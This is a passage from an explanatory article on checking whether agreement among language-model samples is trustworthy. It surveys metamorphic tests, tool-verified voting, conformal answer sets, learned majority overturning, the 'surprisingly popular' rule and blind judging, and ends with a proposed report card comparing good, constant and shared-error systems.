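An evaluator can sometimes know how changing a problem should change the answer without knowing the answer itself. In the problem about Henry's bike trip, moving the second stop from 15 to 10 miles before the end increases the distance between the stops by 5 miles. A model that solves the problem answers 25 and then 30, while a model that ignores the second stop answers 40 both times. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

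The change has to affect something that the wrong answer doesn't account for. Lengthening the trip would not expose the mistake, because it raises the right and wrong answers equally. Negating a yes/no question has the same weakness. A model that treats Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania can consistently answer yes when asked if Philadelphia is the capital and no when asked if it is not.

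Changes that should not affect the answer, such as shuffling the options, are easier to make. Shuffling would expose the shifted solver, because it chooses whichever option comes after the right one. After a random shuffle, its most common choice would have the same content as before only a third of the time, while the ordinary solver's would not change. Shuffling would also expose a model that always picks A, but not one that has learned something false.

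Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can also reveal unstable answers. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers to unrelated questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to the unrelated text rather than imitating the wrong answers.

There is still little evidence that these tests can distinguish a good consensus from a bad one. Shuffling the options in Ding's test showed that many majority answers depended on the options' order, but the test didn't include changes that should alter the answer.

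### Checking votes with tools

A calculation or a proof can support an answer that few samples give. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses calculations to improve training on majority votes. For each reply, a second model translates the reasoning into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the reply's final answer, the reply gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

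Suppose five of eight replies answer 40 and three answer 25. A plain vote returns 40. If the check confirms two of the replies that answer 25 and none of the others, and each confirmed reply counts as five votes, 25 wins by eleven votes to five.

This method did better than plain majority training in all 15 comparisons, which covered five small models on three mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved most on AIME 2024, where its accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, its accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. When the checking model could not run programs, the AIME score was 18.3%, so about half of the AIME gain came from running the code.

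The check judged replies correctly only about 73% to 75% of the time, and fewer than 40% of the replies it approved were right. This explains why extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed reply. With a very weak checking model, the winning answers were less stable than under a plain vote.

A program based on a reply's reasoning can also repeat any misreading in it. If the reasoning leaves out Henry's second stop, a program that follows it faithfully calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and confirms the wrong answer. The method should therefore catch arithmetic errors more easily than misreadings.

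Checking the answer against the problem itself is safer. Liao and colleagues did this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are different. If A were a knight, B would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible, so A is a knave and B is a knight. A logic program can check a proposed solution against both statements, no matter how many model instances agree on it. The model solved 52.1% of such puzzles before training, 48.6% after majority training and 78.5% after training with the logic check. However, a model still has to translate the puzzle into logic correctly, and most questions have no such formal version.

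By contrast, *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside check. Its method rewards the leading answer only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. In the 50/40/10 example, the wrong leader gets no reward because it leads by only 10 points. Across five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.6% with plain majority training. But a constant answer would pass both thresholds, as would the shifted solver. The method works when strong majorities are usually right, but it can't be used to check whether they are.

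### Calibrated sets of answers

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to decide when a system should act on its answer and when to ask a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues applied it to debates between three models. The method averages the probabilities that the models give each option. It then uses half of the questions, with their labels, to set a threshold low enough that the right answer's average probability clears it about 95% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option above the threshold. If only one is left, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person decides.

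Unlike an entropy threshold, this procedure takes into account whether the votes go to the right answer. Suppose it uses vote shares as probabilities. The solver gives the right answer 70% of the votes on every question, so the threshold is 0.7 and only the right answer remains. The shifted solver gives the right answer 10% of the votes, so the threshold drops to 0.1 and all four options remain.

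If new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This doesn't guarantee that 95% of single answers are right. The guarantee can fail if the threshold is calibrated on one year's exam and applied to the next.

Wang and colleagues counted how often the method left more than one option after a unanimous debate, and so flagged the answer for review:

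| Subject | Threshold | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 0.005 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 0.003 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | varies | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, accepting only the unflagged answers would raise the accuracy of unanimous answers from 85% to about 96%, and people would have to review the 39% that were flagged. Results varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged nearly everything, because an option needed a probability of only 0.003 to stay in the set. In mathematics, it failed to flag 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers.

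A much simpler rule did about as well without any calibration. Flagging every answer with an average probability below 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Most of the ability to detect errors therefore came from the models' stated probabilities. Labels are still needed to check whether those probabilities are reliable, since a fixed threshold would accept wrong answers with high stated probabilities.

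### Learning when to overturn a majority

A model can also learn from labelled examples when to reject the most common answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final answer, either by choosing one solution or by combining parts of several. They used about 40,000 problems with known answers and rewarded the model only for being right.

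On AIME 2025, single solutions from Qwen3-1.7B were right 35.7% of the time. A majority vote over eight solutions scored 45.9%, and the trained model, which read those solutions, scored 50.0%. An untrained model that read the same solutions scored 44.9%, so reading them without training did not beat voting. The training examples also had to include a suitable mix of cases where the majority answer was right and cases where it was wrong. When Zhao and colleagues used only cases where it was wrong, the trained model's score fell to 46.1%.

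The gains were largest when the most common answer had few votes. When it had many, the trained model did about as well as voting. The trained model is therefore most useful when the samples are divided, and it offers little protection against a unanimous mistake. It also depends on what it learned from the labelled problems applying to new ones. This held for solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, but all the tests were mathematics competitions.

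In *Minority Sentinel*, He and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when the lone dissenter in a three-model debate was right. It used 22 features, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter held its position. The classifier never overturns a unanimous answer. In 686 debates that ended two against one, it overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, which raised accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 1.7 percentage points. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each test using the same labelled cases, so the true gain is probably smaller. With one threshold for all the tests, the gain was 1.1 points.

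*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes a way to overturn majority answers without labels. The method divides 128 samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group keeps more of its vote if its samples agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, from 40.7% to 42.2%. Excluding questions with near-unanimous groups, the method corrected the majority on 366 questions and overturned a correct majority on 185.

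This gain arises because, for this model, groups that agreed internally and had similar reasoning were right more often on average. The shifted solver would produce the same groups and transfers of votes, so the method would favour its wrong answers just as strongly. On some questions, trusting the less certain groups worked better, but Sakai and colleagues found no way to identify those questions without labels. Asking the model to rate the truth of its own answers didn't help. When one answer was right and another wrong, it rated the right one higher only 47% of the time.

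### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, people give their own answer and predict what share of others will agree. The answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer yes and expect 95% of others to do so. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to answer yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% answer yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and wins.

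The rule works if the people who know the truth also expect the majority to get it wrong, but this is an assumption. The same numbers could come from a question on which the majority is right and 20% hold a fringe belief that they know is unpopular. The rule would then choose the fringe belief.

Repeated samples from one model don't have the knowledge structure that the rule needs. A sample that answers no comes from the same distribution as one that answers yes, and it has no private information about Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also prompted the models for votes and predictions separately, so individual votes weren't linked to predictions.

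The researchers tested both the rule and its reverse, which chooses the answer that is less popular than predicted. The reverse was right 80% of the time on 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but it did no better than chance on the other three sets of questions. Nobody could therefore know which version to use on new questions without checking some answers.

The 80% figure is probably due to the exam's questions being selected because leading models got them wrong. A rule that usually follows the majority will do badly on such questions, and its reverse will do well. Reversing each model's majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%. On the factual questions, where the models knew more, the ordinary rule was right 60% to 82% of the time within single models, about the same as voting.

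Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using the models' predictions to flag questions on which a strong consensus is likely. A person or a tool could then check those answers.

### Comparing free text

Free text often has no right answer, so the evaluator can use a blind comparison of quality instead. A judge sees the consensus reply and a dissenting one in random order, without knowing which is which or how many instances support each. For the child's birthday party, the judge might compare the bland suggestion with the pirate treasure hunt. If the consensus replies usually lose, agreement is favouring the worse replies.

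For a conversation between instances, the judge could compare a late passage with an early one of the same length. The judge should also see the original task, because a good late passage can seem strange out of context. In 100 comparisons between equally good texts, a given side would win 60 or more about 3% of the time, so a 60 to 40 result is fairly strong evidence of a preference.

The judge may share the models' bias, especially if it is another instance of the same model. Raters tend to favour familiar text, so a judge could prefer the stock reply for the same reason the models produced it. The comparison would then measure their shared preference again.

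He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their divided debates after reading the full transcripts, so the judging was not blind. It overturned 70 wrong majorities and 94 right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. They attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debating models. The judge was still better than random at choosing which dissenters to back, since 43% of those it backed were right, compared with 25.5% of all dissenters. But overturning majorities helps only when the dissenters are right more than half the time, so a judge that is not accurate enough could produce the same result without sharing the models' blind spots.

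Before relying on a judge, an evaluator could test it on pairs of texts where the better one is known. An editor could make such a pair by replacing the specific advice in a useful reply with generalities. A judge that often prefers the vaguer version isn't fit to assess a consensus. Blind comparison of this kind is a proposal; the earlier tests of consensus selection did not include it.

### A report card for three systems

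Suppose three systems take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Each system always gives the same answer to the same question. The first is a good system that is right 90% of the time. The second always answers A. The third is the earlier model, which makes a shared error by always picking the longest option. That option is right on 30% of these questions.

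| Measure | Good | Constant | Shared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the same question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the most common answer | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Agreement across questions | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeps the same content when the options move | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Follows an edit that makes another option right | About 90% | 0% | 0% |
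| Expected right answers on 20 anchors | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Options left by a conformal set with an 85% target | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The share of the most common answer, agreement across questions, mutual information and shuffling the options all identify the constant system, but none separates the good system from the one that picks the longest option. Separating those two requires anchors, a conformal set or an edit to the question.

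An edit could replace "Africa" with "South America" in a question about the highest mountain in Africa. If the options are Kilimanjaro, Elbrus, Aconcagua and Denali, the good system switches from Kilimanjaro to Aconcagua, while the system that picks the longest option stays with Kilimanjaro. The edit reveals this difference even if the evaluator doesn't suspect that length is the problem.

The conformal set depends on the chosen target. With a target of 95%, it would include all four options even for the good system. This system's votes are unanimous whether it is right or wrong, so they can't be used to separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

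This report card is a proposal. Its figures follow from the definitions of the three systems, and no study has tested the whole combination on real models. Real systems will be harder to classify because they can mix kinds of behaviour. For example, the earlier model solves 60% of the questions and answers A to the rest. An evaluator can still use the anchors to detect this default by checking accuracy separately for each answer choice. Of 40 anchors, the model would answer A to about 22 and get 10 of those right, while its other 18 answers would all be right.
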